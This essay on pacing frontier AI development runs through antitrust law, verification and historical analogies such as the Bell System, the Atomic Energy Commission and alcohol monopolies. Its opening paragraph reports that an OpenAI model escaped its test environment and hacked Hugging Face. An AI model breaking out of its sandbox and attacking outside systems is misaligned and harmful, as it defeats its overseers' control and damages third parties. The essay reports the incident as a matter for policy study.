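A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development. Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

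On 4 September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework at once. Their letter, on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), describes coordinated pacing as probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. About a week later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the industry had to slow the rate at which it improved its models so that work on the risks could keep up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

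The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, was a much weaker document. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

1. Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
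3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

A company could satisfy all four layers while developing AI as fast as it liked. In Gan's model, a common rule on speed did far more good than extra safety work without such a rule. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

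### How would anyone measure the speed?

In November Pachocki published the history of OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text during the first stage of its training. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

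Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A laboratory at its loss limit could therefore keep making its models much better at programming without crossing it.

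Limits on computing power have a different weakness, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same computers. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, two years after a law capped the computing power used in training, developers could build under the cap what would have taken eight times as much computing power when the law began. The cap would have to keep falling to hold capabilities steady.

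### What a conditional promise assumes

In 2015 Altman thought that people almost certainly could not stop AI. In July 2026 OpenAI, his company, wrote that the world might one day need to pace AI development and that it hoped to help build the tools for doing so. Everyone in this debate still accepts that laboratories compete and that competition makes them hurry. The statements challenge the claim that nobody can change this in time. But most of them still treat the race as a given for any single company, which will not slow down until its rivals do.

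Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a game in which each player does better by rushing whatever the others do, as in the opening example of two firms. Anthropic's offer does not fit that game, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would keep rushing even after checking that its rivals had stopped, unless cheating brought a penalty. Anthropic says it would stop, so from its point of view the race is closer to the stag hunt that Carlsmith describes, where each player wants to do what the others do. Reliable information about whether rivals had stopped might then be enough to end the race. But Anthropic might not resist the temptation to take a large lead, so a sensible rival would want penalties as well.

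A company's conditional promise to slow down is worth less when more rivals must comply first. If five rivals have to stop, and each independently has an 80% chance of passing inspection, the chance that all five pass is only 33%. If the condition covers only the company's two closest rivals, the chance is 64%. A company that sets a demanding enough condition could keep its promise for years without ever slowing down.

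OpenAI's partial pause after the Hugging Face incident is evidence that a laboratory can slow down without waiting for its rivals. The company acted on its own, but it stopped only some of its frontier work, and the incident had given it a strong commercial reason to do so. Pachocki's proposed limits also do not seem to require rivals to act first. Of the 2026 proposals from inside the companies, his relies least on the premise that others will not stop.

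### When the law requires rivals to compete

Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 to break up cartels, groups of competitors who agree to raise prices or sell less. Section 1 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". This law complicates the view that competition between laboratories is a natural fact, because if they cannot stop racing, one reason may be that they risk punishment for agreeing to stop.

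A court would take a case under Section 1 in roughly three steps:

1. **Was there an agreement?** A company that stops by itself has agreed with nobody and does not violate Section 1, even if its rivals then do the same.
2. **Was it of a kind that is always illegal?** Lawyers call such agreements illegal per se. They include agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, and the court does not listen to excuses for them.
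3. **If not, did it do more harm than good to competition?** This test is the rule of reason. The person suing must show harm, such as higher prices or fewer products. The companies may answer that the agreement also helps competition, and the other side may reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have helped as much.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. If a court saw it as a limit on output, the laboratories would lose at the second step. *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which Felstead quotes for the rule against such limits, would probably be of little help to them. The Supreme Court did not apply the automatic ban in that case because college football cannot exist unless the teams agree on some rules, but AI companies can make AI without agreeing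 on anything. The NCAA, which governs college sports, also still lost under the rule of reason.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes the third step difficult too. The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless design and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies may defend an agreement by showing that it improves competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is too dangerous for their industry. Laboratories would be making nearly the same argument if they defended a pause on the ground that racing causes accidents.

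Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never dealt with the companies. The second reason doesn't distinguish AI much from engineering, since most victims of a badly designed bridge never hired the engineer either. The scale of the possible harm is a better argument, but a judge would have to decide how likely that harm was, and experts disagree widely about that.

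The laboratories would do better to defend a narrower agreement to use a common test and publish the results. Askell and colleagues observed that customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is. Published results would let customers compare models, which makes competition work better. Courts generally judge joint safety standards under the rule of reason. The argument that shared information helps competition supports joint testing, but it is much harder to apply to a promise to stop work when a model fails.

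Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses. If a six-month pause cost customers $4 billion, the companies that agreed to it could owe $12 billion, and any one of them might have to pay the whole sum. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government has promised not to. Felstead argues that the prospect of years in court is enough to deter a company's lawyers, whatever the verdict.

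### Four ways to organise a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have worked out the most detailed scheme for a joint pause. Under it, developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate and reduce the danger, and work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance. The scheme has four versions, which differ in what makes a developer stop.

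| Version | Why a developer stops | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | It chooses to, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Anyone may carry on |
| Agreement | It has promised the other developers | High, and possibly illegal per se | Enforcing it produces evidence against the members |
| Common auditor | It has a contract with an auditor who tests every member's models | In between | One company's failure still stops another's work |
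| Legal requirement | A statute obliges it to | Very little | A legislature has to act first |

Even the voluntary version has legal limits. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive told investors on a call how the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. A laboratory that publishes an essay offering to stop developing AI if its competitors do the same makes a somewhat similar offer. But the essay is addressed to governments and the public, and it concerns catastrophe rather than prices.

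The third version is easier to defend because each company signs a contract only with the auditor. But courts can treat separate contracts as one agreement if each company signed because it expected the others to. The companies could reduce that risk by having the auditor stop only the company whose model failed. Its competitors could then overtake it, which is the reason companies give for refusing to pause alone.

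Felstead points out that the commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that make a pause work are also what a prosecutor would use to prove that competitors had made an illegal agreement. If two firms signed a penalty contract like the one in the earlier discussion of Askell and colleagues, promising to delay their products, that contract could be the main evidence against them at trial.

Official encouragement does not remove the antitrust risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies that had propped up petrol prices with the apparent approval of federal officials. Trump's signature on the accord would not protect the companies if they used its regular meetings on safety standards to agree on a pace of development. The state lawmakers' letter would not protect them either, because a state can exempt companies from federal antitrust law only by adopting a clear policy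 and actively supervising them. But companies may lobby together for a law that restrains them all, so endorsing "Pacing the Frontier" carried little legal risk.

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They have since opened a joint public inquiry into new ones. When Felstead described the inquiry at the end of June 2026, several submissions had asked for protection for safety work between AI laboratories, and the agencies had not yet issued guidelines. New guidelines could explain when the government would judge a pause under the rule of reason, but they would not bind judges, private plaintiffs or the states.

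### Writing a speed limit into law

If Congress required developers to stop at a given threshold, a company that obeyed would not be conspiring with anyone. By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, as the one that would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The Act would also place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

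Such a limit could make a large difference. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, task length grows 64-fold in two years. If a regulator lengthened the doubling time to 12 months, it would grow only fourfold. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and at the present rate task length would grow about 23-fold in that time.

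The AI Futures Project proposes that the government limit danger more directly, by assessing the risk each company is running and capping it. This is part of a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to prepare.

In an invented example, a regulator lets each company run a 1% risk of catastrophe a year. One company is developing AI at a speed of 10, and each unit of speed adds 0.2% to the risk, for a total of 2%. It can comply by halving its speed, or by doing enough safety work to halve the risk per unit. The extra work that safety requires (the "alignment tax") would then help a company compete, since the company with the best safety research could go fastest.

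The combined risk could still be high even if every company stayed under the cap. If five companies each run an independent 1% risk, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 4.9%, and with ten companies it is 9.6%. The regulator would have to tighten the cap as companies entered the industry, or divide a fixed total among them. It would also have to assess each company's risk, and nobody can yet measure a 1% chance of catastrophe nearly as precisely as an inspector can measure a car's exhaust. A company that stood to lose months of work would dispute the estimates.

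### A precaution or a cartel?

Critics of the industry distrust the companies' motives for wanting a slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but adds that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation determines which uses of technology are profitable. He also notes that Amodei's company is winning the current race and preparing to sell shares, and he does not want the industry to police itself.

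Suppose two AI companies each earn 100 a year from customers and spend 60 of it developing their next models. If both stop development for a year and customers keep paying, each company's profit rises from 40 to 100. A cartel would also want this pause, so the companies' support for it is weak evidence that they fear an accident.

Whether a pause benefits the two leading companies depends on whether it also limits others. If the leaders stop while a third company catches up, they lose their lead. If the rules also keep the third company from reaching their level, they keep both their lead and the money they save by pausing. A frontier-wide limit would probably have to restrict the third company too, because a newcomer that passed the limit would be just as dangerous. The government could take back some of the leaders' gain by requiring them to spend their savings on safety research or to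 open their existing models to rivals on fair terms.

In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a way to test whether the leading company is sincere about slowing down, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The company should agree not to use its top model for frontier research, and should give everyone else access to it. Howard did not want to slow AI down himself, but thought that a company which did should be willing to give up its advantage. He claimed that the frontier would then stay where it was "by definition", but a rival could use the model to build a better one, and the rule would only apply to that rival afterwards. The proposal would at least prevent the leading company from using the pause to profit from its lead.

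Anthropic gave its critics more reason for suspicion in October, when Politico published a draft AI bill the company had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill then before Congress, and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Four days after the leak, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would revise the draft. In November, Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for legislation and listed steps the company had taken voluntarily in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

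The draft bill is a good reason not to let the companies write the rules, but a slowdown may still be needed. A pause would harm customers as an ordinary cartel does, by making them pay more or wait longer for a product, but it might prevent accidents that would be worse. Under *Professional Engineers*, judges cannot weigh these harms against each other, though Congress can. Felstead, who wants room for a pause, opposes a general exemption for AI companies and asks for a narrow one with conditions that prevent companies from using it to collude.

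### Checking that a rival has stopped

A statute applies only to companies under its jurisdiction, and the leading laboratories are in more than one country. Dean Ball, one of OpenAI's signatories, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. If the two governments made a treaty and each imposed the limit at home, their companies would not need an agreement with one another. Each government would still want proof that the other was enforcing the limit.

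Anthropic distinguishes detecting a violation from the harder task of verifying compliance. A satellite photograph may reveal a suspicious data centre, but a government verifying a pause has to satisfy itself that none exists. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips involved also have innocent uses. Before a pause starts, the parties have to agree on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

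The essay's precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Inspectors from each country watched the destruction and monitored the gates of a missile factory in the other. They could identify missiles by sight, but racks of chips in a data centre look the same whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, so inspectors there would need access to records of what the chips were doing. Even with good inspections, the treaty lasted only until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

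How quickly inspectors find a secret project matters a great deal, as it did in Fudenberg and Koh's models. If inspectors had a 50% chance each quarter of finding a project that kept up the industry's recent pace, they would find it after six months on average. By then, the project's models could complete tasks almost three times as long as models in the countries that stopped could. One project in eight would still be hidden after nine months, when its models could complete tasks almost five times as long.

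Laboratories have begun to publish some of what inspectors would need. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If a company claimed to have paused, its division of computing power should show a sharp change. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have.

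An outside evaluation that autumn showed how hard it is to share the results. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That fear is reasonable, since publishing such details might speed up the race. Neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to interpret much of the removed evidence.

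METR is an American nonprofit that Anthropic had invited in. American labs would be less willing to admit a Chinese inspector, and Chinese labs would probably be just as reluctant to admit an American one. Governments might solve this with inspectors whom both sides trust, or with devices that report how a chip is being used without revealing the program it runs. Favaro and Clark note that verification regimes for other technologies took decades to build, and they do not think there will be that much time for AI.

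## What happened when a monopoly or the state replaced competition?

Antitrust law usually forbids rivals to agree not to compete, but governments have sometimes deliberately ended competition. American officials let one company take over most of the telephone system and made atomic energy a government monopoly, and many state governments took charge of selling liquor. These cases are relevant to proposals to merge or nationalize the AI laboratories, although each industry resembles AI only in some ways.

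### One telephone system

After the Bell telephone patents expired in 1894, independent companies began to compete with the Bell System, AT&T's group of companies, in thousands of American cities. The two sides usually refused to connect their networks, so a business that wanted to reach everyone in town needed two telephones, which was inconvenient but good value. According to Mueller's *Universal Service* (1997), a business in Indianapolis paid $72 a year in 1898 to reach 2,286 other subscribers. After a competitor arrived, it paid $94 for two telephones and could reach 21,000.

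In 1907 AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, proposed a regulated monopoly under the slogan "one system, one policy, universal service". He argued that a telephone becomes more useful the more people it can reach, and that the parts of a national network would work together properly only under central control. In return for the monopoly, AT&T would let the government regulate its prices and service. By "universal" Vail meant that every subscriber could call every other. According to Mueller, the promise of an affordable telephone in every home came decades later.

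Vail's purchases of competitors brought antitrust lawsuits and calls for nationalization. In December 1913 AT&T settled with the Justice Department in a letter known as the Kingsbury Commitment. The company promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies, and let some independents use its long-distance lines. The independents celebrated, but each long-distance call carried a ten-cent surcharge, and Mueller found no sizable independent that took up the offer. The Justice Department also let Bell and the independents swap territories, which left each with about as many telephones as before and no local competitor.

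By then many customers wanted a single system, and people were joining whichever network had more subscribers. In Buffalo, where Bell had nearly three times as many subscribers, the independent company kept losing ground even though it advertised lower rates and installed automatic switching. In nearby Jamestown, where the same independent was larger than Bell, its share grew. In 1917, 63% of Kentucky's voters approved an exemption for telephone companies from the state's ban on mergers, and in 1921 Congress removed the remaining federal obstacles to such mergers.

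Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, assign the government a larger role in the monopoly's return. The federal government ran the telephone system for a year from July 1918, and they argue that Postmaster General Albert Burleson used that year to push the companies to consolidate. They also think the Kingsbury Commitment held back monopoly better than most historians believe. Mueller's figures are consistent with both accounts. The number of places with competing exchanges fell from 1,864 in 1913 to 1,450 in January 1918, and to about 1,000 after the war. The decline had begun before the takeover, but it seems to have sped up around that time.

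The monopoly gets credit for some of what competition had already achieved. By 1920 telephone lines reached practically every American community, and 86% of Iowa's farms had a telephone. But only about 30% of households nationwide had one, compared with 92% just before the break-up of the Bell System in 1984. Regulators helped expand service by letting long-distance charges subsidize local service, but Americans also became much richer, so the figures do not show how much the monopoly contributed. Its harms are easier to see. Prices usually rose when competing exchanges merged, and Ohio's regulators refused to let a new company serve the village of New Washington, even though the company offered lower rates and had the village government's support.

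The telephone monopoly won over its customers because a single network let them all call each other. People who use different AI models can already write to each other and share their work, so they would gain little from everyone using the same one. A government that wanted a single AI company would have to persuade the public with the safety argument alone.

### Protecting the network from a plastic cup

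AT&T also cited its responsibility for the network to keep out other companies' equipment. Customers could not attach anything to a telephone unless the telephone company had supplied it. One of the forbidden products was the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the telephone and kept people nearby from overhearing. Its maker, who had sold more than 125,000 since 1921, complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1948. The FCC took seven years to rule against him.

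The FCC found that the device did no physical harm to the network, but counted it as harmful to the public because it could make the speaker's voice quieter and less clear. A federal appeals court disagreed. Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America*, pointed out that a caller could get the same effect by cupping a hand over the mouthpiece, and that the effect was limited to the two people talking. He wrote that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

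Twelve years later the FCC applied that test to the Carterfone, which connected telephone calls to two-way radios. AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over the whole telephone system, because outside suppliers would divide the responsibility for making it work and would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. Writing for the FCC, Johnson (1968) rejected this argument in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*. AT&T could ban harmful devices and set reasonable technical standards for the rest, but it could not ban harmless devices along with the harmful ones.

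State regulators thought the FCC had gone too far. According to the website History of Computer Communications, they published a study in 1973 of 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' own equipment and concluded that such equipment had clearly made telephone service worse. But they had asked AT&T for the data, and AT&T hoped to reverse the FCC's decision. A collection of faults in customers' equipment also cannot show whether it failed more often than AT&T's own.

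A company with a monopoly on advanced AI could argue, as AT&T did, that outsiders must not connect their products to its models because it alone is responsible for safety. It would sometimes be right, since a tool that gives an AI agent control of laboratory equipment could be dangerous. The FCC's remedy, a standard that separates harmful products from harmless ones, would suit AI too, but someone has to be able to tell which products are harmful. Engineers knew fairly well what could damage a telephone line, whereas AI developers still disagree about what their tests prove.

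### What the break-up did to invention

In 1974 the Justice Department sued to break up the Bell System. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that Bell then had more than 85% of local and long-distance service and 82% of the telephone equipment market. Competitors said Bell used its local networks to shut them out, since long-distance companies and equipment makers needed a connection to those networks to reach customers. Bell's parent company, AT&T, settled in 1982. Its local companies became seven independent firms on 1 January 1984 and had to give every long-distance company equal access to their networks.

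Defenders of the old system worried about Bell Laboratories, which had produced the transistor, the solar cell and work that won nine Nobel Prizes. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not. After the break-up, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than expected from the comparison (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). Bell's own patents fell by 24%, but it produced no fewer important inventions.

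An earlier remedy, in 1956, left Bell intact but required it to license all its existing patents free of charge. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that this produced a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. A likely reason is that a company that licensed Bell's patents still needed access to Bell's network to sell telephone equipment. Similarly, making an AI laboratory share its discoveries might do little for rivals that could not rent enough computers.

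Economists usually count the extra patents as a benefit of the break-up, but people who want to slow AI down could see them as a drawback. If the estimate also applies to the years before the break-up, the monopoly was holding patents in its fields about 16% below what they would otherwise have been. Many safety researchers want a much larger slowdown. The reduction was also indiscriminate, because a monopoly that shuts out competitors also shuts out their safety inventions.

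### The state monopoly on atomic energy

In 1946, as the Cold War was beginning, Congress gave the government a near-total monopoly on atomic technology. The Atomic Energy Act put the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge and made no provision for private companies to use atomic energy commercially. The act's main purposes were to keep secrets and build weapons. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history by the staff of the AEC's successor, describes how the government reversed this policy within eight years.

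The US government pursued nuclear power because it was afraid of falling behind Britain and, above all, the Soviet Union, not because the country urgently needed the electricity. In 1953 Atomic Energy Commission member Thomas Murray spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would side with the Soviet Union if it won. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 therefore opened the technology to private companies and made the growth of a commercial industry a national goal.

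The monopoly had kept companies out of nuclear power for eight years, so a government can hold back a commercial technology when it controls the materials and the knowledge. But the monopoly did not stop the race with other countries, and that race became the reason for ending the monopoly. The state was not especially careful either. American, Soviet and British open-air weapons tests spread radioactive fallout far from the test sites.

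American politicians now make Murray's argument about AI and China. But AI companies are spending enormous sums of their own accord, while electricity companies in the 1950s needed persuading because they saw high costs, little prospect of quick profits and a risk of accidents. The AEC offered them research, subsidies and seven years without charges for the use of nuclear fuel. Some Democrats in Congress thought this was too slow and proposed in 1956 that the government build six pilot plants itself, but their bill narrowly failed. The commercial nuclear industry was the result of a political choice, and Congress could easily have chosen differently.

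### Insurance that the market would not sell

Fear of liability, rather than any new regulation, was about to halt the nuclear industry. Private insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, far more than they offered any other industry but too little for a serious accident. The owner of the Indian Point plant, near New York City, said it would not load fuel until someone solved the problem. General Electric said it would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois unless Congress acted.

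Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in August 1957. The government would provide $500 million of cover for each accident on top of the private insurance, for a total of $560 million. Senator Clinton Anderson set the government's share at a rather arbitrary figure because he did not want to give the industry a "blank check". Congress could vote to pay more after an accident. Walker and Wellock note that the law guaranteed victims some compensation, but judge that it was largely meant to promote the industry.

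If an accident did $2 billion of damage, the insurance would have covered $560 million, and the victims would have borne the other $1.44 billion unless Congress helped them. Like the AI company in the earlier example, which could lose only what it was worth, a reactor's owner therefore had too little reason to pay for precautions, so a regulator would have to require them.

This limit on liability is the opposite of the court's rule in the two-firm example, and Congress adopted it after companies asked for protection. If AI companies could not insure themselves against a catastrophe, they would have the same reason to ask for a limit, and a legislator who granted it would speed up the race.

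### One agency with two jobs

The 1954 Act made the AEC responsible for promoting nuclear power and for protecting the public from it, while it continued to build weapons. Promotion and safety soon conflicted. In January 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build an experimental type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's expert advisers reported that there was not enough information to be sure it would be safe. The AEC refused to give the report to the governor of Michigan, and before the commissioners had ruled on the permit, its chairman announced that he would attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one. One of the three who voted for it said that waiting for reasonable assurance of safety "might delay a very important program".

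Walker and Wellock do not accuse the AEC of ignoring safety. Its staff wrote careful rules, and it admitted publicly that accidents could happen. But the AEC could visibly prove progress by having reactors under construction, and doubts about safety were matters of judgement that it could leave to be settled later. Its critics in Congress were also pressing it to go faster.

Competition between manufacturers then added to the regulators' workload. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to create a market. Westinghouse copied the offer, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on such contracts. Sales rose from four plants in 1965 to 31 in 1967. Many of the new designs were at least four times as large as any reactor the industry had run. Between 1965 and 1970 the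 AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%, so each employee had nearly five times as much work.

Larger reactors created a fear that a core could lose its cooling water and melt through the containment building. Safety then depended on the emergency cooling system. The AEC nevertheless moved money from research on this problem to developing a more advanced type of reactor. In small-scale experiments in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency water escaped without reaching the core. The test equipment differed a great deal from a real reactor, so the result was a warning but did not prove that a real emergency system would fail. The AEC tried to keep the result from the public and from the congressional committee that oversaw its work.

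Congress considered separating the two jobs as early as 1956, but committee staff advised against it because qualified people were hard to find. Congress did not abolish the AEC until 1974, when, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Commission*, it divided the agency's work between an energy research agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The separate regulator did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. After the accident, nuclear plant operators began to inspect one another.

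A government that wants to win an AI race and decides whether American models are safe has the same two jobs as the AEC. It would be under even more pressure if it owned half of the companies or ran a national AI project. AI regulators would probably also have trouble hiring experts and keeping up with systems much larger than the ones they knew. The AEC's record suggests that a separate body should make safety decisions from the start, with its own budget and a duty to publish its advisers' warnings.

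### Selling alcohol without wanting to sell more

When the United States ended prohibition in 1933, each state could license private businesses to sell alcohol or take over part of the trade itself. The second option was a compromise between banning alcohol and letting companies profit from selling as much of it as possible. Most Canadian provinces and several Nordic countries have government monopolies too. *Estimating the public health impact of disbanding a government alcohol monopoly* describes Sweden's Systembolaget, which has had a monopoly on shop sales of stronger drinks since 1955. Systembolaget has an explicit duty to reduce harm from alcohol, does not aim to make a profit, and reports to the health ministry.

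A shop owner who earns $3 on each bottle gains $3,000 from an advertisement that sells another thousand, while the salaried manager of a state shop doesn't have this incentive to advertise. A monopoly can also run fewer shops, offer no discounts and stop advertising altogether. Customers, including the many who drink moderately, then find it less convenient to buy alcohol and sometimes pay more.

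Few governments have created alcohol monopolies in recent decades, so researchers have mostly studied what happens when one weakens or ends. *The IARC Perspective on the Effects of Alcohol Policies*, a review of evidence for the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, covers 13 such studies. Most found that people drank more, or that more people drank heavily. It gives two of the results in detail:

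| Place | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, which ended its monopoly in 1990 | Consumption by the whole population, 1961–2008 | 9% more alcohol (p < 0.10) |
| Washington State, which privatized its liquor stores in 2012 | Purchases by individual households | 26% more alcohol bought each month to drink elsewhere (p < 0.05) |

The Polish result misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Poland was also changing from a communist economy to a market one in 1990. The Washington result covers only purchases from shops. Some households may have bought less in bars or neighbouring states, so total drinking may not have risen by 26%.

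Another review, *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, assessed earlier reviews. Two of them, covering 15 studies, concluded that privatization had consistently increased excessive drinking. One concluded that restoring a monopoly reduced it. All had low quality ratings, and although the findings were consistent in direction, the size of the effect remained unclear. The studies also cannot isolate the effect of the profit motive, because privatization often changes the number of shops, their opening hours and their prices at the same time.

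Sherk, Stockwell and colleagues (2023), in *The public-private decision for alcohol retail systems*, modelled how more public ownership or complete privatization would affect health and the economy in Finland. Such models help a government compare its options, but they add little independent evidence that ownership affects drinking, because they need estimates of that effect as inputs.

Many alcohol monopolies have lasted, though often in a weaker form. *Regulating Availability* describes a broad movement among American states, beginning in the 1980s, to privatize parts of the trade and raise more money from alcohol taxes. Sweden and Finland gave up their monopolies on imports and wholesale trade in 1995 after they joined the European Union, but kept their state shops.

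Some AI products, like alcohol, do more harm the more people use them. A company that earns money from every hour people spend talking to a chatbot has a reason to keep them talking, and a public provider with Systembolaget's duties would have no such reason. But the surviving monopolies in Sweden and Finland control shops, while private companies make the drinks. A state shop for AI would leave laboratories racing to develop more powerful models, which could be dangerous before anyone sold them. Sweden can also keep its monopoly whatever other countries do, because most of the harm from Swedish drinking falls on Swedes. A country that took the profit out of its own AI industry would still be exposed to an AI accident in another country.

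## What happened when rules limited rivalry but kept the rivals?

Governments can also leave an industry's firms in place and restrict only one way they compete. American regulators did this to fishing boats, banks and airlines. Nuclear plant owners accepted a different kind of limit by letting one another inspect how they ran their reactors.

### Why boats went out in storms

The death rate in American commercial fishing is about 30 times the average for all jobs. *A Safer Catch?* (Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan, 2022) describes how fisheries managers made some of the danger worse. To protect fish stocks, managers first limited the number of boats. Owners bought more powerful boats, so managers limited horsepower, length, gear and crew, and owners found other ways to catch more. Managers also set a total catch for the whole fleet and closed the season once the boats had reached it. During these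 seasons, which fishermen call derbies, each boat could keep whatever it caught until the closure, so crews fished around the clock, overloaded their boats, put off repairs and sailed in bad weather.

Suppose a fishing derby lasts eight days and a storm covers two of them. A captain who stays in port loses about a quarter of their catch for the year to the boats that go out. If the captain instead owns the right to 2% of the total catch, known as an individual quota or catch share, nobody else may take those fish, and the captain loses only two days by waiting. Captains with quotas still compete to fish cheaply and sell well.

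Fisheries scientists tended to blame the race on greed and short-sightedness, while economists blamed insecure rights to the fish. Quotas were a fair test of the two explanations because they changed the rights but left the fishermen much the same.

Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016), in *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*, studied the boats that catch sablefish off the West Coast. The season lasted nine days in 1994, but seven months after managers introduced full quotas in 2001. The researchers matched fishing records with wind data to estimate how likely a boat was to start a trip in bad weather under each system. The average yearly rate of fishing on high-wind days fell by 79%. *Dangerous Fishing May Be Endangered* (2016), an article from NOAA Fisheries, which manages federal fisheries, adds that the rate of safety incidents reported by the Coast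 Guard fell by 87%.

In KQED's *Study: Program to Protect Fish Is Saving Fishermen's Lives, Too*, Niaz Dorry of a fishermen's alliance objected that quotas drive small boats out of business, and that fewer people die when fewer are at sea. The sablefish fleet shrank by 30%, which could explain why there were fewer accidents, but not why the remaining boats avoided the wind, unless the boldest captains had left. When Pfeiffer and two new colleagues later looked only at boats that fished both before and after the change, the sablefish results were much the same.

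### Where quotas did not help

The later study covered eight fisheries. Where they could, the researchers compared each fleet with a similar one whose rules had not changed, to remove trends that affected both. The table combines two overlapping fisheries in the Gulf of Mexico.

| Fishery | Season before quotas | Season after quotas | Change in the rate of high-wind trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sablefish | 8 days | 214 days | About −40% |
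| Snow and tanner crab | 16 days | 229 days | About −44%, with no comparison fleet |
| Gulf reef fish | 99 days for red snapper | All year | About −35% |
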